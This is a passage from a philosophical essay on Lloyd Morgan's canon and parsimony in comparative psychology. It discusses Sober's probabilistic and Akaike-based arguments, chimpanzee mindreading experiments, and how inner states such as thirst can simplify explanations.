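There is a tempting proof that the lower explanation is always the safer bet. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, sets it out using a ranking of mental states that Dennett introduced. A first-order state is about something other than a mental state, such as a dog's belief that there is a bone in the garden. A second-order state is about a mental state, such as the dog's belief that its owner sees it digging. A system with no mental states at all has only "zero-order" intentionality. If we assume that anything with second-order states also has first-order ones, then

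Pr(at least second-order) ≤ Pr(at least first-order).

No experiment could make it more likely that a dog has at least second-order states than that it has at least first-order ones, because any animal that fits the first description also fits the second.

But these two descriptions are compatible, since a dog with second-order states fits both. People who use the canon want to say that the dog has only first-order states, or that the amoeba has no mental states. Sober explains the difference with apples in a basket. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the basket is empty, a 20% chance that it holds exactly one apple, and a 70% chance that it holds exactly two. The chance of at least one apple is 90%, which is necessarily higher than the 70% chance of at least two. But exactly two apples is three and a half times as likely as exactly one, and seven times as likely as none.

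For animals, the rival hypotheses are that the animal has no mental states, only first-order states, or both first-order and second-order states. The laws of probability allow us to rank these in any order. To put "no mental states" at the top, we need evidence about how common each kind of animal is, or a well-supported theory that predicts this. Sober points out that the canon is supposed to guide us before we have any such evidence. He borrows Bertrand Russell's phrase "theft over honest toil" to criticize simply postulating the ranking.

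### Silence and denial

Part of the tempting proof still holds, and it supports the razor of silence. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) starts with two theories, one that asserts only A and one that asserts both A and B. The first can't be less probable than the second. If we have evidence for A and none for B, the razor of silence says we can sensibly assert A and say nothing about B. The razor of denial goes further and asserts that B is false.

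Let A be the claim that certain chemical reactions move the amoeba towards food, and B the claim that some of the states involved represent food. Someone who asserts both A and B takes an extra risk of being wrong, and so does someone who asserts A and denies B, because both are claiming more than A alone. The reasoning that favours silence about B over belief in it therefore also favours silence over denial.

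The five-step argument therefore justifies only leaving open whether the amoeba has a cognitive state. To deny that it has one, we need another premise. This could be a reason to think the state improbable from the start, which Descartes thought he had for worms and flies. It could also be that we have failed to find something we would expect to find if the state were there.

Suppose we begin by giving a dog a 30% chance of understanding latches. If trial and error would get it through the gate just as reliably, then seeing it get through leaves the chance at 30%. Thinking of the lower explanation has not reduced it. But suppose we also watched the dog learn and saw a long period of fumbling, which we would expect from nine in ten dogs that don't understand latches and only one in ten that do. The chance that it understands falls to

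(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.045,

or less than 5%. We could now reasonably deny that the dog understands latches, but our reason would be the fumbling.

The razor of silence also applies only when one theory contains the other. The theory that Hans could calculate doesn't simply add a claim to the theory that he watched people's heads. Either could be true without the other, so there is no extra claim to stay silent about, and Pfungst needed an experiment to decide between them.

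Morgan himself seems to have wavered between withholding judgement about higher faculties and favouring explanations that appeal to lower ones. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, by Roger Thomas (1998), quotes him as saying that we are "logically bound not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" until someone gives good reasons to. Fitzpatrick finds that Morgan also sometimes used the canon to defend the lower explanation. Some of his successors do so openly. Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall, quoted by Fitzpatrick, wrote in 2006 that without clear evidence of a more complex process we must "conclude" that a simpler kind of learning is responsible.

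Fitzpatrick calls accepting a lower explanation merely because one can think of it "armchair denialism". His example is the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argued in 2008 that first-order states could explain the experiments that seemed to show metacognition (thought about one's own mental states) in animals. Carruthers provisionally concluded that animals lack it. But he also offered the premise that metacognition is probably rare in nature because it is so demanding. If that is right, his denial has some support that the canon alone could not give.

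### Are lower processes more common?

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth has defended the canon in a similar way. She argues that habituation and classical conditioning are widespread among animals, while more sophisticated processes are probably much rarer, so a lower explanation is more likely to be correct before we look at the details. This is the right sort of reason, because it is a claim about animals that could turn out to be false.

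Heyes provides some of the best evidence for the part about conditioning. She describes a survey of vertebrates by Euan Macphail, who counted a species as capable of associative learning only if it passed demanding tests. One sign he looked for was "blocking". If an animal has already learned that a light comes before a shock, and the experimenter then adds a noise to the light, the animal learns less about the noise than it otherwise would. Macphail found evidence of associative learning in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and later researchers have reported blocking in insects and molluscs.

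An animal that can learn by association may not have used that ability on a particular task, since human beings can learn by association and also reason. To support the canon, we would need to know how often associative learning produces behaviour that a higher process could also explain. The philosopher Irina Meketa argues that the usual figures for this rest on circular reasoning. Suppose researchers attribute a skill to conditioning in 90 of 100 species, but in 60 of those 90 they did so only because conditioning was one possible explanation and they followed the canon. Those 60 cases cannot then support the canon. The psychologist Randy Gallistel goes further, arguing that richer kinds of information processing explain even standard conditioning experiments better than traditional associative theories do.

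A background estimate can still help with particular species. Fitzpatrick agrees that metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain. Chimpanzees, however, are closely related to humans, who certainly have it. Heyes makes the same point about the biological demands of large brains. These demands give us a reason to doubt that a small-brained animal has a demanding ability, but a large-brained animal already meets them in return for some benefit. These considerations favour lower explanations in some species and higher ones in others, while the canon favours lower ones in every species.

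Morgan had an evolutionary argument for his canon, which most philosophers have thought hopeless. In 1998 Sober objected that Morgan assumed a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but not the reverse, even though the pattern of evolution he described allowed both. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, now defend the argument's logic. They find that it assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage.

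These assumptions could support the canon if trial and error gets dogs through gates as well as understanding would. Dogs would have trial and error whether or not they had understanding, so understanding would give them no further advantage at gates. If it gave them none anywhere else, then by the second assumption it would not have evolved. We would then have a reason to deny that dogs have understanding, rather than just a reason not to claim that they do. Denying it requires a premise of this kind, that understanding would give dogs no advantage anywhere else.

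The premise also has to cover different ways an ability could arise. Understanding might have evolved because it helped dogs' ancestors hunt, and a dog might then use it on a latch. A new ability could also arise as a by-product of some other change, without bringing any advantage. Clatterbuck and Sober say their main aim is to show where Morgan's argument for the canon fits in his larger framework, not to defend the argument or the canon. One can therefore accept that Morgan reasoned well from his assumptions and still reject the canon because the assumptions are doubtful.

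### Which explanation is simpler?

Despite Morgan's warning, many psychologists defend the canon as an application of parsimony, or Ockham's razor. But it is hard to decide what to count. Heyes notes that Ockham's razor is about the number of things in an explanation, whereas the canon is about their kind. One higher process is not obviously more complicated than several lower ones working together.

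The primatologist Frans de Waal has used parsimony to argue for higher processes in chimpanzees. For example, people and chimpanzees might both comfort companions who have lost a fight, and people might do it because they recognise distress. If chimpanzees recognise distress too, the ability could have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If chimpanzees rely on a simpler mechanism instead, the two mechanisms may have had to evolve separately. The higher explanation is therefore simpler if we count evolutionary changes, but the lower one is simpler if we count the abilities we attribute to chimpanzees.

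However, the number of evolutionary changes depends on when the lower mechanism evolved. If chimpanzees comfort others through associative learning that the common ancestor already had, they needed no new mechanism. Both accounts then require recognising distress to have evolved once, before the two lineages split on one account and afterwards in the human line on the other, so the number of changes is the same.

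Sober accepts that de Waal's hypothesis can require fewer evolutionary changes than its rival, but doubts that this is enough to make it more probable. He concludes only that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it. That probability could rise from 10% to 20%, for example, and chimpanzees would still probably lack the trait.

Simplicity can be measured in other ways than by counting changes or abilities. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris lists nine definitions that researchers have used for cognitive processes. Under some of them, a process is simpler if it is common among animals, uses little energy, or has few parts. Under another, it is simpler if the animal needs little experience to use it, which can count against associative learning. If an animal solves a problem at the first attempt, an associative explanation requires it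 to have had suitable experiences beforehand, and researchers who didn't see them have to assume them.

In a dispute about puffins, both sides had a reasonable claim to the simpler explanation. In 2020 Annette Fayet and her colleagues reported that two puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, had scratched themselves with sticks, and they argued that the birds were using tools. Benjamin Farrar suggested that a puffin playing with a stick might have scratched itself by accident, an explanation he called "simple and likely". Many birds do play with objects, and tool use is rare. But other researchers pointed out that puffins already build nests, which requires fine control and some ability to judge materials, so using a stick as a tool might require few new abilities. Both sides had only two observations to go on.

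The philosopher Tobias Starzak argues that using one scale consistently would not help. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, illustrates his argument with beauty. People in different cultures would rank the same faces differently, and no ranking would give us a reason to think that the people at the bottom were better than those at the top. Similarly, a psychological process's low position on a scale is not in itself a reason to believe that the process is at work. There would have to be a link between a process's low position and the truth of explanations that cite it, and nobody has established one for most of these scales.

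### Correcting for bias

Another defence of the canon doesn't depend on simplicity. People readily see human thoughts in animals, and a rule that favours lower explanations may counteract this. Meredith Karin-D'Arcy, whom Fitzpatrick quotes, wrote in 2005 that the canon forces researchers to "dig deeper" when they design experiments.

But a bias towards overestimating animals does not justify an unlimited correction. If I know that my bathroom scales read two kilograms too high, I should subtract two kilograms, not write down the lowest weight I could possibly have. Nobody has measured how far psychologists overestimate animals, and they sometimes underestimate animals too. Fitzpatrick recalls that researchers once assumed, without much direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. The philosopher Cameron Buckner says that people also underestimate animals by judging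 them against an exaggerated idea of how well humans usually perform. In *Morgan's Canon*, Steward (2018) argues that people have misunderstood the canon and extended it to cases where it does not apply.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls evidentialism, which says we should not endorse an explanation in terms of one cognitive process over another, whether higher or lower, unless the evidence gives us reason to prefer it. The evidence can include the animal's brain, way of life and relatives as well as its behaviour. Believers in clever horses must meet the same standard as under the restraining canon, and so must sceptics. Evidentialism also drops some users' demand for results that no lower process could possibly explain. Scientists can almost never rule out every alternative, and usually have to judge which explanation is more plausible overall.

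Mercado doubts that evidence will settle many disputes. He says the canon leads to unjustified verdicts about animal minds, but relying on evidence alone leads to "deadlocked juries". Voudouris gives a supporting example. In a 1999 experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, scrub jays hid peanuts in one place and kibble in another. After the researchers let the birds eat their fill of one food, the birds searched for the other, even where someone had secretly removed it. Many researchers have taken such results as signs that jays remember particular past events.

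In 2023 Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner compared two computer models of these birds. In one model, the bird stores memories of earlier visits and compares them with its present situation before deciding where to hide food. In the other, each success or failure only strengthens or weakens the bird's tendency to hide food in a place. Both models could account for the results of 28 experiments.

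A follower of the conservative canon would accept the second model. A follower of the restraining canon would reject the first for now and might have no view about the second. An evidentialist would accept neither until something else favoured one of them. This leaves the question undecided, but it accurately reflects what we know and leaves us a reason to run another experiment. A tie-breaking rule would be an improvement only if it picked the true model more often than chance.

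### Treats wrapped in paper

Heyes thinks associative explanations should always be considered when an animal does something intelligent, but never accepted by default. Her main example is a study in which Victoria Horner and her colleagues let six female chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought a slice of banana for the chooser only, and the other brought a slice for her and another for a partner next door. The chimpanzees chose the second colour significantly more often, but chose at random when there was no partner. The researchers took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

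The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes suggests that each chimpanzee had come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to like the bell, because she always heard it just before she ate. The token for feeding both animals produced a second burst of rustling only when a partner was next door. This extra reward could have led her to choose that token more often, even if she didn't know or care what her partner needed.

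Heyes says only that Horner and her colleagues should have considered this possibility, and that somebody now has to test it. One test would be to serve the partner's banana in a silent wrapping. A chimpanzee who had been choosing for the sound should then lose her preference, while one who had been choosing for her partner's sake should keep it. The test would not be perfect, because the sight of a partner eating might have become rewarding in the same way, but we would learn more from it than from asking which explanation is lower.

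Even if the rustling explanation were correct, it would not show that chimpanzees do without cognition. Heyes counts associative learning as cognitive, and contrasts it with "super-cognitive" processes such as reasoning. Modern associative theories include memory and attention, and treat learning as something that happens in the animal's mind, sometimes without any change in behaviour. But they usually assume that the animal represents events only in what she calls a "thin" sense, through traces of sensory stimulation that cannot be correct or incorrect. These traces are closer to Burge's sensory registration than to representation in his sense, so whether they count as cognitive again depends on the criterion for cognition.

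Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, doubts that the labels "cognitive" and "associative" mark two basic kinds of process. He suggests that researchers often form hypotheses by analogy, sometimes with human psychology and sometimes with theories of associative learning, and that the labels reflect where a hypothesis came from. If he is right, knowing that an explanation is associative tells us less about the animal than people tend to assume, and we have to look at the states and processes the explanation includes.

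### How researchers use the canon

Philosophers have mostly attacked the canon as a way of choosing between explanations, but the psychologists who value it may be using it for something else. Farrar et al. (2021) surveyed 210 researchers for *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, and more than 70% agreed at least somewhat that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Many who added comments called the canon ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Those who defended it mostly defended an idea they associated with it, such as parsimony.

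A second survey, *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025), asked 220 comparative psychologists more directly about the canon, the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations, and the role of parsimony. Respondents mainly interpreted the canon as a principle of parsimony, and did not seem to think its purpose was to separate associative processes from cognitive ones. About half said that the canon, the distinction or both were useful for designing control experiments.

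*Morgan's ghosts* takes the survey to show that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly than they once did. The survey is better evidence of what researchers think now than of how much their views have changed, since nobody put the same questions to earlier generations. It also can't establish whether the canon is justified. Designing a control is different from drawing a conclusion. A psychologist can ask "Could the horse be doing this without arithmetic?" and put blinkers on the horse to test it, without believing that the answer is probably yes.

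Voudouris builds his own proposal on this difference. He argues that psychologists can legitimately use simplicity to generate hypotheses but not to choose between them. He compares this use of simplicity to the economist's model of a perfectly competitive market, which helps people think even though they know that real markets don't meet its conditions. A psychologist can likewise pretend that common processes are simpler and look for an explanation that uses only those. If that explanation makes different predictions from the existing one, it was worth finding, even if the reasons for calling it simple are poor.

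This is useful because alternatives are hard to think of. Researchers had studied memory in food-hiding birds for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative model. Voudouris also suggests that simpler explanations are easier to search for than more complex ones. There is a lower limit to how much energy or experience a process could require, but no obvious upper limit, so the search for simpler alternatives has a smaller range to cover.

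Researchers who search only in that direction might test many lower explanations and never think of the higher one that is true. Voudouris recommends that they use several different idealizations, including similarity to human psychology, to cover more of the possibilities. The discovery of the honeybee dance supports this advice. Karl von Frisch proposed that bees tell one another where to find food, and he needed decades of work to establish it. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, on which bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start.

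## Can positing an inner state make an explanation simpler?

An inner state can replace other items in an explanation, although people who appeal to parsimony against cognitive states usually treat it as one more item to include. Thirst is a familiar example of what psychologists call an intervening variable, an unobserved state posited between stimuli and responses.

Suppose four things affect a rat's behaviour towards water: going without a drink, eating dry food, eating salty food and spending time in the heat. Each of them affects five responses: how much the rat drinks, how fast it runs to a water bottle, how often it presses a lever for water, how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water, and how strong a shock it will accept to reach the water. If every cause acts on every response directly, we need 4 × 5 = 20 links. If the four causes make the rat thirsty, and thirst produces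 the five responses, we need only 4 + 5 = 9.

Connecting m causes to n responses takes m × n direct links, or m + n links through one inner state. With one cause and five responses, positing thirst would raise the number of links from five to six. With two causes and two responses, there would be four links either way. An inner state therefore makes an explanation simpler only when there are enough causes and responses to connect.

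The account with nine links also rules out some results that the account with twenty allows. Suppose six hours without water and ten grams of dry food make a rat drink the same amount. If both act only through thirst, they make the rat equally thirsty, so it should also press the lever equally often after each. With twenty separate links, it might press twice as often after one as after the other. If rats did that, one state of thirst would not be enough, however simple it made the explanation. Physiologists have had to distinguish two kinds of thirst, because animals that have lost blood volume want salt as well as water, while animals whose cells have merely dried out want water.

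### Weighing simplicity against fit

We therefore need a way to decide how much simplicity is worth when the simpler account fits the data less well. Sober takes one from the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who published it in the 1970s. In statistics, a model has adjustable parameters, which are numbers that it leaves open and that researchers set to fit their data. An extra parameter never makes the best possible fit worse, so if fit were all that mattered, the most complicated model would always do at least as well as any simpler version of it. But a model with many parameters can also fit accidents in the data that will not happen again. Akaike's criterion subtracts a penalty for this:

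score = log(probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters.

The score uses the natural logarithm, and a higher score is better. It estimates the model's predictive accuracy, which is how well the model, once fitted to old data, will predict new data from the same source. Akaike proved from fairly general assumptions that the estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average but may be wrong in a particular case.

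Sober gives an example using lung cancer figures for four groups of 1,000 people. There are 3 cases among people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 30 among those who only smoke, 20 among those exposed only to asbestos, and 50 among those with both risks. A model with three parameters, for the background rate, smoking and asbestos, adds the separate effects and predicts about 47 cases in the last group. A fourth parameter, for an extra effect of combining the two risks, would make the fit perfect. But it would raise the logarithm by less than 0.1 and add a penalty of 1, so the criterion favours leaving it out. Leaving out the asbestos parameter would also remove a penalty of 1, but it would lower the logarithm by more than 9, so the criterion favours keeping it.

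The penalty for a parameter is the same whatever the parameter describes. Sober therefore finds it hard to make sense of Morgan's canon in this framework, because the canon favours lower mental processes over higher ones however many parameters each requires. The penalty also doesn't depend on the number of causes. An organism's chance of survival might depend on gene variants at ten places in its genome, but a model could still have only two parameters, one for the chance without any favourable variants and one for what each variant adds.

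A good score is a reason to expect good predictions, and Sober points out that we can sometimes expect a model we know to be false to predict better than one we know to be true. He adds that the score estimates how close the fitted model is to the truth, in a technical sense of closeness. Even so, if a model with an inner state scores best, we can't conclude that the state probably exists.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

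Sober applies the criterion to experiments on whether chimpanzees are mindreaders, meaning only that they form beliefs about others' mental states. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Dominant chimpanzees usually take all the food they can see, so a subordinate does best to go for food the dominant cannot see. Before the researchers let them in, both animals could look under their doors at the food and at each other.

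In the most important condition, one piece of food lay in the open and the other lay behind an opaque barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. They might have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant was moving towards, so the researchers gave them a head start and sometimes kept the dominant's door shut until they had chosen. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* describes a further condition with a transparent barrier. Subordinates showed no preference for the food behind it, so they did not simply like food near barriers.

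In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) went on to vary what the dominant had seen earlier. An experimenter hid one piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two opaque bags. The subordinate always watched, but the dominant watched only on some trials. Eight of the nine subordinates got more of the food when the dominant had not watched, and the ninth did equally well in both conditions. The result was the same when the dominant saw the food hidden but did not see the experimenter move it to the other bag. In another experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Seven of the eight subordinates got more food against the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both.

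But how much food a subordinate gets also depends on the dominant, which may reach the food faster if it knows where it is, as Heyes (2015) suggests in *Animal mindreading*. The subordinate's willingness to approach is a better measure, because the dominant's door was still shut when the subordinate set out. Subordinates held back significantly more often when the dominant had watched the food being hidden than when it had not. When the experimenter moved the food or replaced the dominant, the differences were in the expected direction but not significant.

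Other researchers had trouble repeating the results with barriers. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. The subordinate chimpanzees also got more hidden food than visible food, but this can happen just because the dominant takes the visible piece and leaves. The subordinates did not consistently choose the hidden piece first. Those that tended to approach it first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the dominant's view.

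The two groups measured choice differently. Hare and colleagues judged which piece of food a subordinate was heading for when it was about halfway there, while Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded which piece it touched first, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over food on the way to the rival's door. This difference may account for part of the disagreement, but it would not explain why the type of barrier made no difference.

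### One belief or several?

Sober takes the findings of Hare and colleagues as given and compares two models of them. In the first, a subordinate's choice depends on one belief, about whether the dominant saw the food. This model has two parameters, which are the probabilities that the subordinate takes a piece of food if it believes the dominant did not see it (p) and if it believes the dominant did (q). In the second, the subordinate has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and whether the dominant was present when the experimenter hid the food. Each belief has its own pair of probabilities, so this model has six parameters.

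Some invented figures show how the comparison works. Suppose researchers observe 100 independent choices in each of six situations.

| Situation | Times the subordinate takes the food | Parameter in the one-belief model | Parameter in the separate-beliefs model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food behind an opaque barrier | 72 | p | p₁ |
| Food in the open, same experiment | 41 | q | q₁ |
| Food behind a transparent barrier | 38 | q | p₂ |
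| Food in the open, same experiment | 40 | q | q₂ |
| Dominant absent during hiding | 68 | p | p₃ |
| Dominant present during hiding | 43 | q | q₃ |

The separate-beliefs model can match all six figures exactly, while the one-belief model has to use the averages, 0.70 for p and 0.405 for q. Because the separate-beliefs model has four more parameters, it scores better only if its log-likelihood is more than 4 higher, which means it must make the data more than about 55 times as probable. Its log-likelihood is only about 0.5 higher, so the one-belief model scores clearly better. The one-belief model, which credits chimpanzees with beliefs about what others see, is also the simpler one here.

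The result would be different if chimpanzees treated transparent barriers almost like opaque ones. If the subordinate took the food behind the transparent barrier 62 times instead of 38, the separate-beliefs model's logarithm would be about 6.7 higher, and the model would score better despite the penalty. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli found no difference between barriers. If this is typical of chimpanzees, the belief that the dominant did not see the food can't play the role that Sober's model gives it.

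Both models also concern beliefs, but the researchers observed only barriers, doors and choices. To estimate the parameters, Sober assumes that the physical circumstances and the animal's other mental states together determine what it believes. For example, he assumes that whenever an opaque barrier blocks the dominant's view, the subordinate believes that the dominant did not see the food.

Without this assumption, the parameters have no unique best values. Suppose that subordinates take hidden food on 74% of trials. They may always believe that the dominant has not seen the food, and act on this belief 74% of the time. Or they may form the belief on only 80% of trials, and take the food 90% of the time when they have the belief and 10% of the time when they don't, which gives the same rate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). Sober says he does not see how to estimate the parameters without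 the assumption. The assumption is at best an idealization, because real chimpanzees must sometimes be distracted, but he applies it to both models.

### Chains and forks

Sober also uses causal diagrams to explain when the data can support an inner state. In the simplest diagram, a stimulus causes an inner state, which causes a response. Suppose the subordinate forms its belief on 80% of trials, as above, and takes the food on 74%. A diagram without the belief, in which the barrier directly produces the response 74% of the time, fits just as well. Adding a second inner state to the chain wouldn't change the fit either. If we know only how often one stimulus produces one response, we can remove the inner states and still fit the data equally well.

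It is different if the inner state causes two responses, because the diagram then forks. Suppose that each response occurs 90% of the time when the chimpanzee has the belief and 10% of the time when it does not, and that the belief is the only thing connecting them. Each response occurs on 74% of trials, as before. Both occur together on

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65,

or 65% of trials. If the stimulus produced each response separately, both would occur on only 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%. With enough trials, researchers could tell the difference, and snipping out the belief would make the predictions worse.

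Sober proposes a test of this kind using two tasks that Alicia Melis and colleagues gave to chimpanzees in 2006. In one, a chimpanzee could steal food from a person through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one. In the other, it could use a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one. The chimpanzees mostly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, explains that Sober would give a chimpanzee both tasks close together. If it has beliefs about what the person will notice, it should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor when it also chooses the opaque tunnel. If it has instead learned separate rules for tunnels and trapdoors, the two choices should be independent once we account for the circumstances.

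The test works only if the circumstances do not fix the belief. If the chimpanzee formed the belief on every trial, each response would occur 90% of the time and both would occur together 81% of the time. Separate links with the same 90% frequencies would also produce both responses 81% of the time, so the two models' predictions would not differ. But Sober's comparison of the two models assumes that the circumstances do fix the belief. His two methods therefore need opposite assumptions, so researchers could not use both to support mindreading in the same experiment.

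### Does mindreading add anything to reading behaviour?

A chimpanzee cannot observe what another chimpanzee sees, so it has to rely on cues such as barriers and the direction of the other's head. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that such cues would be enough to explain the experiments. A subordinate might have learned, for instance, that dominants are less likely to take food when an opaque barrier stands between the food and their eyes. The subordinate would then be a behaviour-reader, which predicts what others will do without any concept of seeing. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Vonk argue that assuming mindreading makes the explanation no more powerful or economical. Fitzpatrick quotes a later passage in which they say that a mindreader has to draw every inference a behaviour-reader draws, plus further ones about what others see or want.

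Povinelli and Vonk accept that humans read minds. They suggest that our common ancestor with chimpanzees could already sort behaviour into abstract kinds, and that humans later evolved a further system that interprets the same behaviour in mental terms. *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004) concludes that the second system would be very hard to detect in chimpanzees, because it depends on the first and nobody knows which behaviour each can produce. According to Halina, the sceptics led by Povinelli claim that the current kind of experiment could not provide evidence of mindreading even in principle.

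Povinelli and Vonk are right that a mindreader has to notice the cues, but that doesn't mean it needs every rule a behaviour-reader has, plus some more. Just as thirst replaced the twenty direct links between causes and responses, a belief about what a dominant has seen might replace many rules linking particular cues to particular predictions.

But Sober's way of counting parameters makes simplicity too easy to achieve. In one version of his model, the subordinate first forms beliefs about barriers and doors, and then infers from them whether the dominant saw the food. By assuming that each step always happens, Sober can include these steps without adding any parameters, but the chimpanzee would still have to take them. Povinelli and Vonk are concerned with how much the chimpanzee has to do, not with how simple the model is for the scientist who fits it.

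The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argued in 2015 that Sober does not adequately answer their objection. According to The Brains Blog, which hosted a symposium on her paper, she proposes applying the methods of model selection to the chimpanzees' own mental models of behaviour. A chimpanzee, like a scientist, has to predict new cases from limited experience. If it predicts better with a simpler mental model, mindreading could give it an advantage over a behaviour-reader that uses the same cues.

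Suppose a young chimpanzee learns to use four cues (a barrier, a turned back, darkness and distance) to predict whether a dominant chimpanzee will take some food, guard it, or punish another chimpanzee for taking it. If it learns a separate rule for each pairing of cue and prediction, it has to learn the strength of 4 × 3 = 12 connections. If it connects all the cues to one inner variable, roughly "the dominant can see the food", and that variable to the three predictions, it has to learn only 4 + 3 = 7. With few encounters to learn from, a chimpanzee with twelve connections is more likely to mistake coincidences for rules. It also has to learn separately how each new cue affects each prediction. A chimpanzee with the inner variable can generalise: if a dominant with leaves over its face fails to take some food, it can expect that dominant not to punish a thief either.

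This answers Povinelli and Vonk better than Sober does, because it describes what a mindreader could do that a chimpanzee with separate rules could not. It does not show that chimpanzees evolved this ability, since animals often lack abilities that would be useful to them. The chimpanzee in the example would gain the same advantage from any single variable that connected the same cues to the same predictions, even if it did not represent seeing.

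The philosopher Robert Lurz has suggested such a variable, which Andrews describes. A behaviour-reader might group many situations by whether the other animal has a direct line of gaze to something. This is a fact about eyes, objects and the space between them, and the chimpanzee need not think of it as a mental state. To cover the experiments with hidden food, the behaviour-reader would also have to remember whether there was a direct line of gaze when the experimenter hid the food. A line-of-gaze model could then use the same two parameters, p and q, as Sober's one-belief model for all six situations in the table. It would fit equally well and get the same score.

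Andrews extends the idea to Sober's test with tunnels and trapdoors. A chimpanzee might think of both the transparent tunnel and the noisy trapdoor as ways of being detected. Detection doesn't require a mind; litmus paper detects acid by turning red. A chimpanzee with this concept of detection would tend to choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor together, as Sober expects a mindreader to.

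Researchers have tried to get round the problem by giving animals a cue whose effect on others they have never observed. In a version Heyes proposed in 1998, a chimpanzee wears two pairs of coloured goggles and learns that it can see through only one of them. It then meets people wearing the goggles. Karg and colleagues (2015) adapted this approach from a study in which infants who had worn an opaque blindfold were less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze than infants who had worn a see-through one. Andrews reports that chimpanzees and ravens have passed versions of the goggles test. But she thinks a chimpanzee could pass by learning that whoever wears the opaque pair can't do things, without realising that the wearer can't see.

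The dispute is partly about how much a chimpanzee must understand to count as a mindreader. In 2007 Derek Penn and Povinelli accepted that an animal would be using the right sort of variable if it could group outwardly different behaviours produced by the same mental state into one abstract class. A chimpanzee with a sufficiently general concept of line of gaze or detection might meet that standard. Andrews goes further, suggesting that in some cases knowing the regularities in behaviour just is knowing about mental states. If we instead require the chimpanzee to think of the variable as mental, its choices may never be enough to show whether it is a mindreader.

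### When the inner cause is a hormone

Everyone in this dispute agrees that chimpanzees have minds, but they disagree about what chimpanzees' beliefs are about. The amoeba argument is about whether there is a cognitive state at all. Sober says that his argument also applies to the choice between a model with no mental states and a model with beliefs about the world. He asks why we should assume that introducing mental states could never simplify a model. The thirst example shows that introducing an inner state can simplify a model, but an inner state that is not mental would simplify it just as much.

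When a rat loses fluid, the level of the hormone angiotensin II rises in its blood, and injecting the hormone into a rat's brain makes the rat drink. Suppose this hormone were the only thing connecting the four causes to the five responses. The diagram with nine links would then be correct, and the state in the middle would be a concentration of molecules. Thirst could still be a mental state, because a mental state might consist in a chemical one. But the hormone would reduce the number of links from twenty to nine whether or not its level represented anything, so this reduction can't be what makes the state cognitive.

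The entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes evidence for a common cause from evidence about its nature. In Sober's fork, for example, a chimpanzee might choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor on days when its stress hormones are high and it is wary of everything. The two choices would then go together more often than separate rules predict, even if the chimpanzee had no belief about what the person would notice.

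Some of Hare and colleagues' results might have a cause like this. A subordinate that has watched a dominant stare at the food may become more wary and hang back. Hare and colleagues rejected intimidation as an explanation because, in the trials where the experimenter moved the food, the dominant had watched the first hiding whether or not it saw the move. But a dominant that also saw the move had watched twice, and may have been more intimidating. Replacing that dominant with a newcomer might then have calmed the subordinate.

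Wariness is a much worse explanation of the choice between food behind an opaque barrier and food in the open. It could make a subordinate more or less willing to enter the room, but it would not by itself send the animal to one piece rather than the other. That requires something in the subordinate that differs between the two pieces. In the third experiment of the 2001 paper, subordinates had a similar choice between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen being hidden, and they showed no significant preference. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the changed nature of the competition. They may be right, but the remaining evidence that subordinates are sensitive to what dominants saw earlier comes from experiments that a general level of wariness might be enough to explain.

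Researchers can sometimes narrow down what a common cause is by looking at what else it affects. The encyclopedia entry describes how, at around 18 months, children start spontaneously sorting objects into categories and asking for the names of everything. At about the same time, they begin to pass certain tests with hidden objects and to use the word "gone" for things that disappear. The changes within each pair are correlated with each other, but not with those in the other pair. A general improvement in memory or attention should have affected all four, so it is unlikely to be the common cause.

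The same method could test for wariness in chimpanzees. A wary chimpanzee should also hesitate over unfamiliar food when nobody is watching. If its choices of tunnel and trapdoor correlate with each other but not with this hesitation, general wariness is a poor explanation. The common cause would then be more specific, though it might still be a concept of detection rather than of seeing or hearing.

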